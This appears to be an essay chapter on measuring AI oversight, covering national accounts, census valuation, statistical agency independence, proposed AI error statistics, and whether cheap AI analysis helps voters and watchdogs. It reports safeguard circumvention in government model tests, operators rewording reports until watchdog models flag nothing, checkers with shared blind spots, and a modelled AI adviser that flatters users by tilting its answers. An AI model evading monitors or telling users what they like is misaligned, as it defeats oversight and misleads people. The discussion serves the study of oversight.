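The Second World War made national accounts a planning tool. In 1942 Kuznets and his former assistant Robert Nathan, by then at the War Production Board, used them to show that the American military was ordering more than the economy could produce, and the military eventually cut its targets. In Britain, James Meade and Richard Stone drew up accounts to help the Treasury pay for the war without inflation. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Historic Versions of the System of National Accounts*, the international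 standard descends from a 1947 League of Nations report led by Stone.

### What Kuznets left out

Kuznets excluded from national income unpaid work within the family, which he considered part of family life rather than business, and illegal trades such as bootlegging. Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* recounts his warning that a definite number suggests "a precision and simplicity in the outlines of the object measured" that may not exist. He added that a country with twice the income of another is not necessarily twice as well off.

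Simon Kuznets later wanted a measure of national income that was closer to welfare. In a 1937 passage quoted in *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets*, he proposed subtracting whatever does people a "dis-service", including spending on arms. The economist Diane Coyle explains there that this didn't suit the times, because the president would soon want a measure that didn't shrink when the government bought weapons. In *Treatment of War Output*, Kuznets (1945) recalculated the national product for 1939–43 under several assumptions, such as counting war goods as investment or treating the war as the economy's only purpose, and the total depended on which assumption he chose.

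Statistical definitions keep changing. The UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) updates the national accounting standard to reflect globalisation and digitalisation. It now treats data as an asset that companies produce, though the countries that endorsed the change also stressed its conceptual uncertainties, according to the UN Statistics Division. National accounts can record what companies spend on AI, but not whether an AI system refused the right loan applications.

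### What a census is worth

Because official statistics are free, no price shows what they are worth. Bakker (2014), in *Valuing the census*, estimated the value of New Zealand's census by asking how much worse particular decisions would be without its data. According to SDSN TReNDS's *Valuation of the New Zealand Census* (2018), he put the cost of a census at NZ$198 million and valued 11 uses of the data over 25 years. He discounted future benefits by 8% a year, so NZ$100 of benefit in the last year counts as about NZ$15. The net benefit came to nearly NZ$1 billion, or about five dollars for every dollar spent, according to The Hub's *Valuing the census* (2014), which adds that he did not quantify many valuable uses.

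One of the main uses of population statistics is sharing out health funding. If a district has 110,000 residents but the government thinks it has 100,000, the district gets about 9% less than its share and other districts get more. The country as a whole loses only if the money would have done more good in the undercounted district, and that is much harder to estimate than the size of the error.

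South Africa's government had to decide whether to hold a census in 2016, five years after the last one. Analysts used the record of past population estimates to predict how much funding would be misallocated without a new count. To compare the benefit of a census with its cost, they used a *loss function*, a formula that assigns a cost to each allocation error. The government chose to improve its population estimates instead of holding the census. Allocating funds was only one use of a census, so the comparison probably understated its value. But the case shows that measuring more is not always worthwhile, which should also apply to AI.

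Whether a census is worth its cost also depends on what would replace it. A 2019 valuation published by the Australian Bureau of Statistics compares the Australian census with a hypothetical alternative that the bureau had no plans to adopt. New Zealand's 2023 census cost about NZ$325 million, and in 2025 the government announced that it would replace the census with existing government records and smaller surveys. Benefits on the scale of Bakker's estimate would still exceed that cost by roughly NZ$870 million, ignoring inflation. But dropping the census could be right if the records provide most of the same information for much less money.

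### How the numbers get worse

Statistical agencies can lose their ability to measure without anyone deciding that they should. Almost half of the households approached for Britain's Labour Force Survey responded in 2013, but only about 17% did in 2023. In October 2023 the Office for National Statistics suspended its usual unemployment estimates because they had become too unreliable. It resumed them the following February with new weights and a warning label. Meanwhile, the Bank of England was setting interest rates using doubtful labour market figures.

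Low response matters most when the people who don't answer differ from those who do. Suppose unemployment is really 6%. If 50% of people with jobs and 44% of the unemployed answer, the survey will show 5.3%. If only 18% and 12% answer, it will show 4.1%, though the gap between the groups is still six points. Agencies can adjust for differences in age or region, but not for a difference they don't know about.

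New Zealand's 2018 census also went wrong after Stats NZ moved most of it online. About a sixth of the population didn't respond, and the agency had to fill the gaps from other government records. The study that valued the census so highly did not prevent this. Cook (2024), a former head of the agency, argues that Stats NZ would probably have foreseen the mistakes if it had not ignored the need for expert oversight by users of its statistics, which suggests that a statistical agency needs overseers of its own.

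### A dismissal over job figures

In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), after a weak jobs report that also cut the previous two months' figures by 258,000 jobs. He accused her of manipulating the data but offered no evidence. Revisions like this are normal, because some employers send in their figures late. An agency without the money to keep response rates up may have to base its first estimates on fewer answers, which also makes it easier to accuse of manipulation.

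Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, describes what followed. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a critic of the agency, but withdrew his name after some Republicans objected. In August 2026 the Senate approved Brett Matsumoto, who had worked at the BLS since 2015, by 51 to 47. There is no evidence that anyone has altered the data. The agency has since reported job losses and a jump in inflation, and on the day the Senate confirmed Matsumoto, it published the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing.

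Lack of money and staff has done more visible damage. The BLS cut its sample of consumer prices and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. A 43-day government shutdown also left the country without an unemployment rate for October 2025, which had never happened before. Some of the loss is permanent because nobody can go back and interview households about their work that month.

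Mutikani also reports a plan to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy. Erica Groshen, who ran the BLS from 2013 to 2017, fears that it will cover statisticians. If the staff who approve changes in method could lose their jobs over those changes, even a commissioner who wanted to protect the figures would find it harder to do so.

### Independence and the power to look

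In Britain, a 2007 law created the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament instead of a minister. Its regulatory arm can publicly criticise politicians who misuse statistics. This arrangement protects official figures from interference, but it did not stop the Labour Force Survey's response rate from falling.

Argentina's government had the legal power to collect the best figures in the country, but its interference made its inflation figures less accurate than private ones. It took control of the consumer price index in 2007, and for years official inflation was far below most private estimates. It then fined economists who published their own figures. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013 over the quality of its data.

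Accurate figures can be dangerous too. The political scientist James Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments make societies easier to measure partly to tax, conscript and control them. During the Second World War, the US Census Bureau provided small-area counts of Japanese Americans that helped the army remove them from the West Coast. In the Netherlands, thorough population registers that recorded religion helped the German occupiers find Jews. In 1983 West Germany's constitutional court blocked a planned census until the law better protected people's answers, and it recognised people's right to decide how others use their personal data.

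Confidentiality laws, such as the American ban on using census answers against the person who gave them, are the usual safeguard. They matter to AI oversight because an agency that collected logs from chatbots and lending systems to count errors would also hold millions of users' private conversations and loan applications.

### Counting the firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since September 2023 through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers about 1.2 million firms split into six groups that answer in turn. The original question asked whether a firm had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". About 4% said yes at first, and about 10% did by the autumn of 2025.

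The bureau then changed the question to ask about AI in any business function, and the share rose to about 18%. A shop that used a chatbot to write job advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The new question is probably closer to what most people mean by using AI, but a reader who joined the two series would see a sharp rise caused mostly by the change in wording. Agencies can link the old and new series by asking both questions for a while and comparing the answers.

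Whether a survey counts firms or workers matters as much as how it words its questions. Suppose 90 small firms employ five people each and 10 large firms employ 500 each, and that 10% of the small firms and half of the large ones use AI. Then 14% of firms use AI, but those firms employ 47% of the workers.

The survey is free to use, covers the whole country and appears often, and a single company has little reason to provide any of this. But it measures AI adoption rather than oversight, so a bank that checks every AI decision gives the same answer as one that checks none.

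### Government institutes that test AI

Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute's American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both test developers' models under voluntary agreements. The British institute has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model, whereas a statistical agency can fine a household that ignores the census.

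In a December 2025 report on trends, the British institute found that AI models could complete about half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. It also found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, though this took its experts more than seven hours for one newer model, compared with about 10 minutes for a model released six months earlier. Trends like these are useful because the same body repeats similar tests on competing developers' models, which no developer could credibly do for its rivals.

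Neither institute has the independence of a good statistical agency. The British one belongs to the government's technology department and the American one to the Department of Commerce, so ministers and officials can decide what the institutes examine. When the British institute changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025, the government announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its work would therefore probably not cover a lending system that wrongly refuses people from one neighbourhood. The American centre's tasks include assessing rival countries' AI, and in 2025 it published an unfavourable evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Because the centre also promotes American AI, it has a reason to find fault with foreign models, though the evaluation may well be right.

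### What national accounts for AI would record

The institutes test models before or soon after release, and the Census Bureau counts the firms that use them. Neither measures what matters most for oversight, which is how often AI systems go wrong in use and whether anyone notices. AI accounts could fill this gap with a few regular statistical series.

| Series | Source | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
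| Decisions that AI systems make, by industry | Operators' records, with a business survey as a check | Systems that operators don't know they use |
| Share of decisions that somebody checks | Operators' review records | Approvals by people who didn't look |
| Errors per 1,000 decisions | Independent experts who re-examine a random sample | Mistakes that take years to show |
| Reviewers' unaided skill | Tests without AI | Abilities that are hard to test |

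Kuznets's warning applies to the second series. If firms knew that the government published the share of decisions a human had checked, they could raise it by telling staff to click "approve" faster, which would improve the figure while making oversight worse. Yin and colleagues suggest planting known errors to motivate reviewers, and this would also measure how many of the planted errors a firm's reviewers catch.

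The third series would be fairly cheap to produce. If about 2% of a system's decisions are wrong, experts can estimate the error rate to within half a percentage point by re-examining 3,000 random decisions, whether the system makes a million decisions a year or a billion. At $60 per decision, this would cost $180,000. The agency would have to draw the sample itself, because an operator could leave out its worst cases. It could also examine the decisions on the operator's premises and take away only the counts, so that the state would not collect most of the personal records.

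Sampling would not catch rare disasters. If one agent run in a million ends in a break-in, 3,000 random runs will almost certainly include no break-ins, so a government would still need operators to report incidents.

In national accounts, one person's spending is another's income, so statisticians can measure the economy from both sides and look for errors where the totals disagree. An agency could check figures on computing power in the same way. If cloud companies report selling 100 units to AI developers and the developers report buying 80, either somebody has made a mistake or the agency has missed some developers. No comparable check exists for how closely people examine AI's decisions.

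## Whether cheap AI analysis removes the shortage

Statistics, audits and evaluations are expensive mainly because people do most of the work. AI systems can now read filings, contracts and meeting minutes far more cheaply. If scrutiny costs almost nothing, it may no longer matter that each beneficiary gains only a little from it.

### Scrutiny that anyone can afford

Nobody would buy the $50,000 evaluation alone, because each of its 10,000 beneficiaries gains only $20. If AI cut the cost to $15, any of them would gain by paying for it, and the other 9,999 could use the results for free. If the benefits were unequal, a cut to $500 would be enough for anyone who received more than 0.25% of the total benefit to gain by paying.

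Cheap AI analysis could also help citizens stay informed. In Downs's account, voters stay uninformed because learning takes effort. Each night, a personal AI assistant could read everything a voter's city publishes and alert her only when something matters to her, so she wouldn't need to know what to look for. A charity could do the same for thousands of people. If reading a filing costs 20 cents, the charity could read 5,000 filings for $1,000, without needing a levy, a matching fund or a rich donor.

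This is a strong argument, but it requires the analysis to be very cheap. When the evaluation costs $15, each of the 10,000 people would still prefer that somebody else buy it. If they can't coordinate, they face the volunteer's dilemma, and the chance that nobody buys the evaluation is about 75%. If it costs $1, that chance is still 5%.

Reading AI analysis also takes a citizen's time, even when the analysis is free. If she values her time at $20 an hour, a minute of reading costs her 33 cents. For the voter with a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding an election, learning the better option was worth half a cent, which justifies less than a second of reading.

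### What cheaper information does to an electorate

*Is Cheaper Democracy Better?* (Gersbach, Kravchenko and Martinelli, 2026) models elections in which each voter decides whether to pay for information. If few voters are informed initially and the model has only one equilibrium, cheaper information leads more voters to get it and makes the outcome more accurate. But when the number of voters is odd, cheaper information can have the opposite effect.

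The Cologne committees suggest how this could happen. Suppose a committee has three members, and those without a hint abstain. The first hint is worth 50 points to each member, the second is worth nothing and the third is worth about 19. When most members buy hints, each therefore buys mainly because the others probably will too. If a hint costs 15.7 points, in one equilibrium each member buys one 90% of the time. If the price drops to 14 points, each member buys only 80% of the time in the corresponding equilibrium, and the committee's accuracy falls from 81.8% to 79.6%. The committee could also settle on everyone buying, so a lower price doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy.

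In a country with millions of voters, the more important result is that the share of informed voters tends to zero as the electorate grows, while their number approaches a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare events. If the number averages three, there is a 5% chance that nobody is informed, whether the country has ten thousand voters or ten million. If cheaper information doubled the average to six, that chance would fall to 0.25%. This would be an improvement, but it would come from a handful of people. Gersbach and colleagues conclude that accurate democratic decisions may depend on a few informed voters and on how society pools information.

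Making it easier to learn about policies can also polarize voters and parties. Vaeth (2024), in *Rational Voter Learning, Issue Alignment, and Polarization*, models voters who are unsure which policies suit them and learn just enough to tell which of two parties is closer to them. If voters' true positions form a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, a voter who learns only that she is right of centre will place herself at about 0.8, the average for that side, although most people on that side are more moderate. Voters who think of themselves as more extreme are less likely to switch, so each party can move towards its own members' preferences without losing as many votes. The choice between parties then matters more, which gives voters more reason to learn. Easier access to information speeds up this cycle, and voters can end up worse off because both parties move away from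 the policy that would serve them best.

In this model, voters also learn only about issues that divide the parties. If both parties take the same position on checking a city's AI systems, learning about those systems can't help a voter choose between them, however easy that becomes. Vaeth suggests that electoral reforms that increase the number of parties would give voters reason to learn about more issues. The model is theoretical, and Vaeth notes that researchers still dispute whether American voters cluster around two poles. It also doesn't apply to watchdogs, which have reason to investigate even without an election.

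### When everyone asks the same system

In the earlier example based on Martinelli's model, 1,001 independent voters who were each right 53.2% of the time produced a correct majority 98% of the time. Suppose they all ask one chatbot that is right 90% of the time and vote as it suggests. Each voter is now much better informed, but the majority is right only 90% of the time because the voters are all wrong at the same time. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), a review of research on this problem, explains that adding voters contributes little information if many of them follow one source.

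A chatbot may also learn from people whose opinions it has already shaped. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model people who repeatedly average their own beliefs with those of their acquaintances and the output of an AI system. That output changes according to

a′ = ρ × a + (1 − ρ) × m

Here a is the system's current output, a′ is its next output, and m is the average belief in its training data. The parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of its current output the system keeps, so it updates faster when ρ is low.

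Suppose a majority group is twice as large as a minority group and everyone starts with equally good evidence. The majority should then have two-thirds of the influence on people's final beliefs, but it gets more because people listen mostly to their own group. The following figures come from the paper's formula, with ρ at 0.1 and people five times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other group.

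| Situation | Majority's influence on the final belief |
|---|---|
| Ideal | 67% |
| No AI system | 76% |
| 90% of training weight on the majority | 85% |
| 60% of training weight on the majority | 66% |
| 60%, but mainly the minority relies on AI | 76% |

In the third and fourth rows, everyone gives the AI system half the weight in forming their beliefs. In the last row, the minority gives it 90% and the majority 10%. A training mix that nearly solves the problem in one society does almost nothing in another. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that some training mixes improve learning across all the societies they consider when updating is slow enough, but practically none do when it is fast enough.

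The paper also compares one global system with local ones, such as newspapers or specialised AI models that each learn from the people who know a topic first-hand. In the model, local systems always improve learning compared with having none, and replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. This is a reason to worry about a national chatbot replacing a town's newspaper. But the global system in the model has to use the same training mix for every topic, whereas a chatbot that searches the web can use local sources for local questions. People in the model also get no new evidence after the start, which makes the feedback loop look worse than it might be in practice.

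### Giving voters a chatbot

*BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, reports an experiment with 1,463 Californian voters before the November 2024 election. Each participant answered questions about one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half could consult the state's official voter guide, and half used a chatbot that based its answers on the same guide. Participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Some questions were in-depth and covered material further into the guide.

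| | Voter guide | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to basic questions | 82% | 81% |
| Correct answers to in-depth questions | 76% | 89% |
| Correct answers a week later, without either source | 66% | 66% |
| Reopened the source during that week | 13% | 14% |
| Reported voting on the measure | 85% | 84% |

Only the 18% improvement on in-depth questions is statistically clear. Chatbot users were also about half as likely to be very sure of a wrong answer to an in-depth question.

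The result a week later doesn't have to count against the chatbot, since a voter could ask it again on election day. The small number of people who came back when nobody was paying them is more discouraging. With or without the chatbot, participants said they would want an average of about 45 cents to answer one more question, ninety times the half a cent that learning was worth to the voter in the earlier example. But those who had known little beforehand and had seen their quiz scores asked for about six cents less if they had the chatbot.

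The chatbot used a small OpenAI model from July 2024 and didn't answer about 11% of queries. A newer model would probably do better, but it wouldn't obviously give people more reason to ask questions. The chatbot already made people more curious than the guide did in some respects. About 12% of its users opened information on the other ballot measures, compared with 7% of people with the guide.

Newer experiments mostly show what happens once people do ask a chatbot. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans checked political headlines with a chatbot that ran on GPT 5.1 and searched the web. The chatbot raised their trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even when it leaned the opposite way politically. But it also changed their trust when it was wrong or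 reached no verdict.

*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 331 people in Germany discussed the 2024 European election with a chatbot. Less educated participants were more likely to feel informed afterwards, which is encouraging because conventional voting-advice websites mainly attract educated people who already follow politics. But the study had no comparison group, and 88% of participants had used such a website before.

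### Who asks, and about what

In May 2026, 15% of American registered voters expected to use a chatbot to learn about that year's candidates, and 58% thought it very unlikely that they would, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). The share expecting to use one was 21% among voters under 35, 8% among those over 65 and 9% among people who hadn't decided which party to support for Congress. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) found that 51% of adults didn't use chatbots at all.

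Many more people encounter AI answers without looking for them. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a finding that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries above their search results. These summaries resemble the free information that Downs's voters pick up from the radio, and they may reach people who would never ask a chatbot about politics. But they appear only after a search, so they don't help a person who has never heard of her city's AI system.

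Accuracy is improving quickly. In States United's tests of common questions about voting, 7–8% of answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI contained factual errors in autumn 2025, and none did in early 2026. But 89% of ChatGPT's answers about who was running for governor left out some candidates, and users can't easily tell when a name is missing.

In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) analysed 4.3 million chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025. About 3.9% were political, and in most of those the user wanted practical help, such as information, a draft or an explanation of a document. Users seldom expressed an opinion. They had all either agreed to share their conversations or published them, so they may not represent users in general.

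Zu's definition of political content includes drafting a complaint to an agency or working through an official document, so AI may do more for fire-alarm oversight than for voting. A family that has lost its benefits already has a strong reason to object and may need only help with a difficult appeal. But the agency still needs staff to handle appeals. If it can investigate 200 a year and AI raises the number filed from 200 to 2,000, nine out of ten will wait unless the agency also finds a faster way to investigate them.

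### Records that AI can't reach

Cheap analysis helps only with records that somebody can get. A watchdog could have read every filing OpenAI had published without learning of the Medicare break-in, because the evidence was in the company's logs. Even with full access, analysis on this scale isn't cheap, as OpenAI's bill for searching its own records shows.

Operators may also publish less when AI makes their records easy to analyze. A city that once released 10,000 contracts because nobody had time to read them might release fewer once a charity can search them all overnight. Disclosure laws can limit this, but somebody has to notice what is missing and make the city comply.

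Cheap analysis also gives a watchdog no authority over the operators it investigates. AI can help prepare a case against a bank and might shorten it, but a regulator or court still has to decide the case.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

The cheapest way to check an AI system's decisions is to have another AI system do it, but Catalini and colleagues warn of false confidence when the two share blind spots. Suppose a lending system makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 decisions and an AI checker catches 90% of the mistakes it can recognise. The checker will catch 180 mistakes if it can recognise all 200, but fewer if it shares some of the lending system's blind spots.

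| AI checkers | Mistakes left if checkers err independently | Mistakes left if half lie in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| One | 20 | 110 |
| Two | 2 | 101 |

If the two checkers share a blind spot, the second removes only nine more mistakes. The bank may not discover this by planting errors. If it plants only the kinds of mistake it already knows about, the checker will catch 90% of them but only 45% of the real ones. Using models from different developers should help to the extent that the models were trained differently. To find out how much it helps, people still have to re-examine a random sample of decisions, and those people are the scarce experts the AI checkers were supposed to replace.

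Independence also depends on who owns the model. A watchdog that investigates a developer with the developer's own model relies on the company for its main tool. The company could raise the price, restrict certain uses or change how the model answers, even without bad intent. During States United's tests, Google's AI largely stopped writing summaries for election questions and returned lists of links instead. Before the change, 56% of its answers mentioned the state's official election website, but none of the lists did. A watchdog can avoid sudden changes by running a downloaded model, though that model may be less capable.

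### Operators have AI too

The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) argues that AI helps both good and bad actors pursue the goals they have always had. An operator could try to hide something in a 2,000-page report, but an AI reader copes with length much better than a person does. The operator could hide it more effectively by running drafts through the models that watchdogs use and rewording them until the models flag nothing. Enron made its deals meet the letter of the accounting rules in much the same way, and AI would make this kind of trial and error easy.

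AI advice can mislead people even when the adviser aims to be accurate. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI adviser that also aims to make its user feel good, and so tilts its answers towards what she would like to believe. If a supporter and an opponent of the mayor both asked whether the city's AI system works well, the supporter would get a more favourable answer. Users who don't realise this take the answers at face value, and the beliefs of supporters and opponents move further apart. Those who know about the tilt can correct for it, but they still learn less, because the answers vary less with the facts.

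Mass persuasion seems to be harder. *Don't Panic Yet* argues that predictions about the effect of generative AI on the 2024 elections were overblown, partly because changing many people's minds is difficult. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint, likewise predicts that lasting changes in public opinion will be difficult to achieve and that most people will keep following little political news. But if most people have never heard of an operator's system, the operator may be able to avoid scrutiny by reassuring a few officials, without having to persuade the public.

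### What small watchdogs gain

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that AI will have some of its largest political effects by making monitoring easier for organisations with few resources. This is probably the best reply to doubts that cheap analysis can remove the shortage, because such monitoring doesn't require most citizens to learn anything.

Suppose a charity wants to check 10,000 city contracts for inflated prices. At an hour per contract and $40 an hour, having people read them all would cost $400,000. If AI reads each contract for 20 cents and flags 5% of them, the reading costs $2,000, and an hour of human checking on each of the 500 flagged contracts costs another $20,000. If the work is worth $1 million to the city's residents, a business association that receives 3% of the benefit would gain by paying the whole $22,000. Without AI, it would have to receive more than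 40% of the benefit to gain by paying for the work. The AI will miss some inflated contracts, but for $22,000 the charity's staff could read only 550 contracts themselves.

These gains also fit the result that accuracy may depend on a few informed people. Local radio could carry the charity's findings to voters, as it carried the audits in Brazil, so that each voter would not need to question a chatbot.

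AI analysis saves less money when the records are hard to get. If the city releases the contracts only after a $50,000 lawsuit, the total cost falls from $450,000 to $72,000, and more than two-thirds of what remains goes to lawyers. The business association would no longer cover the cost, since its share of the benefit is worth only $30,000.
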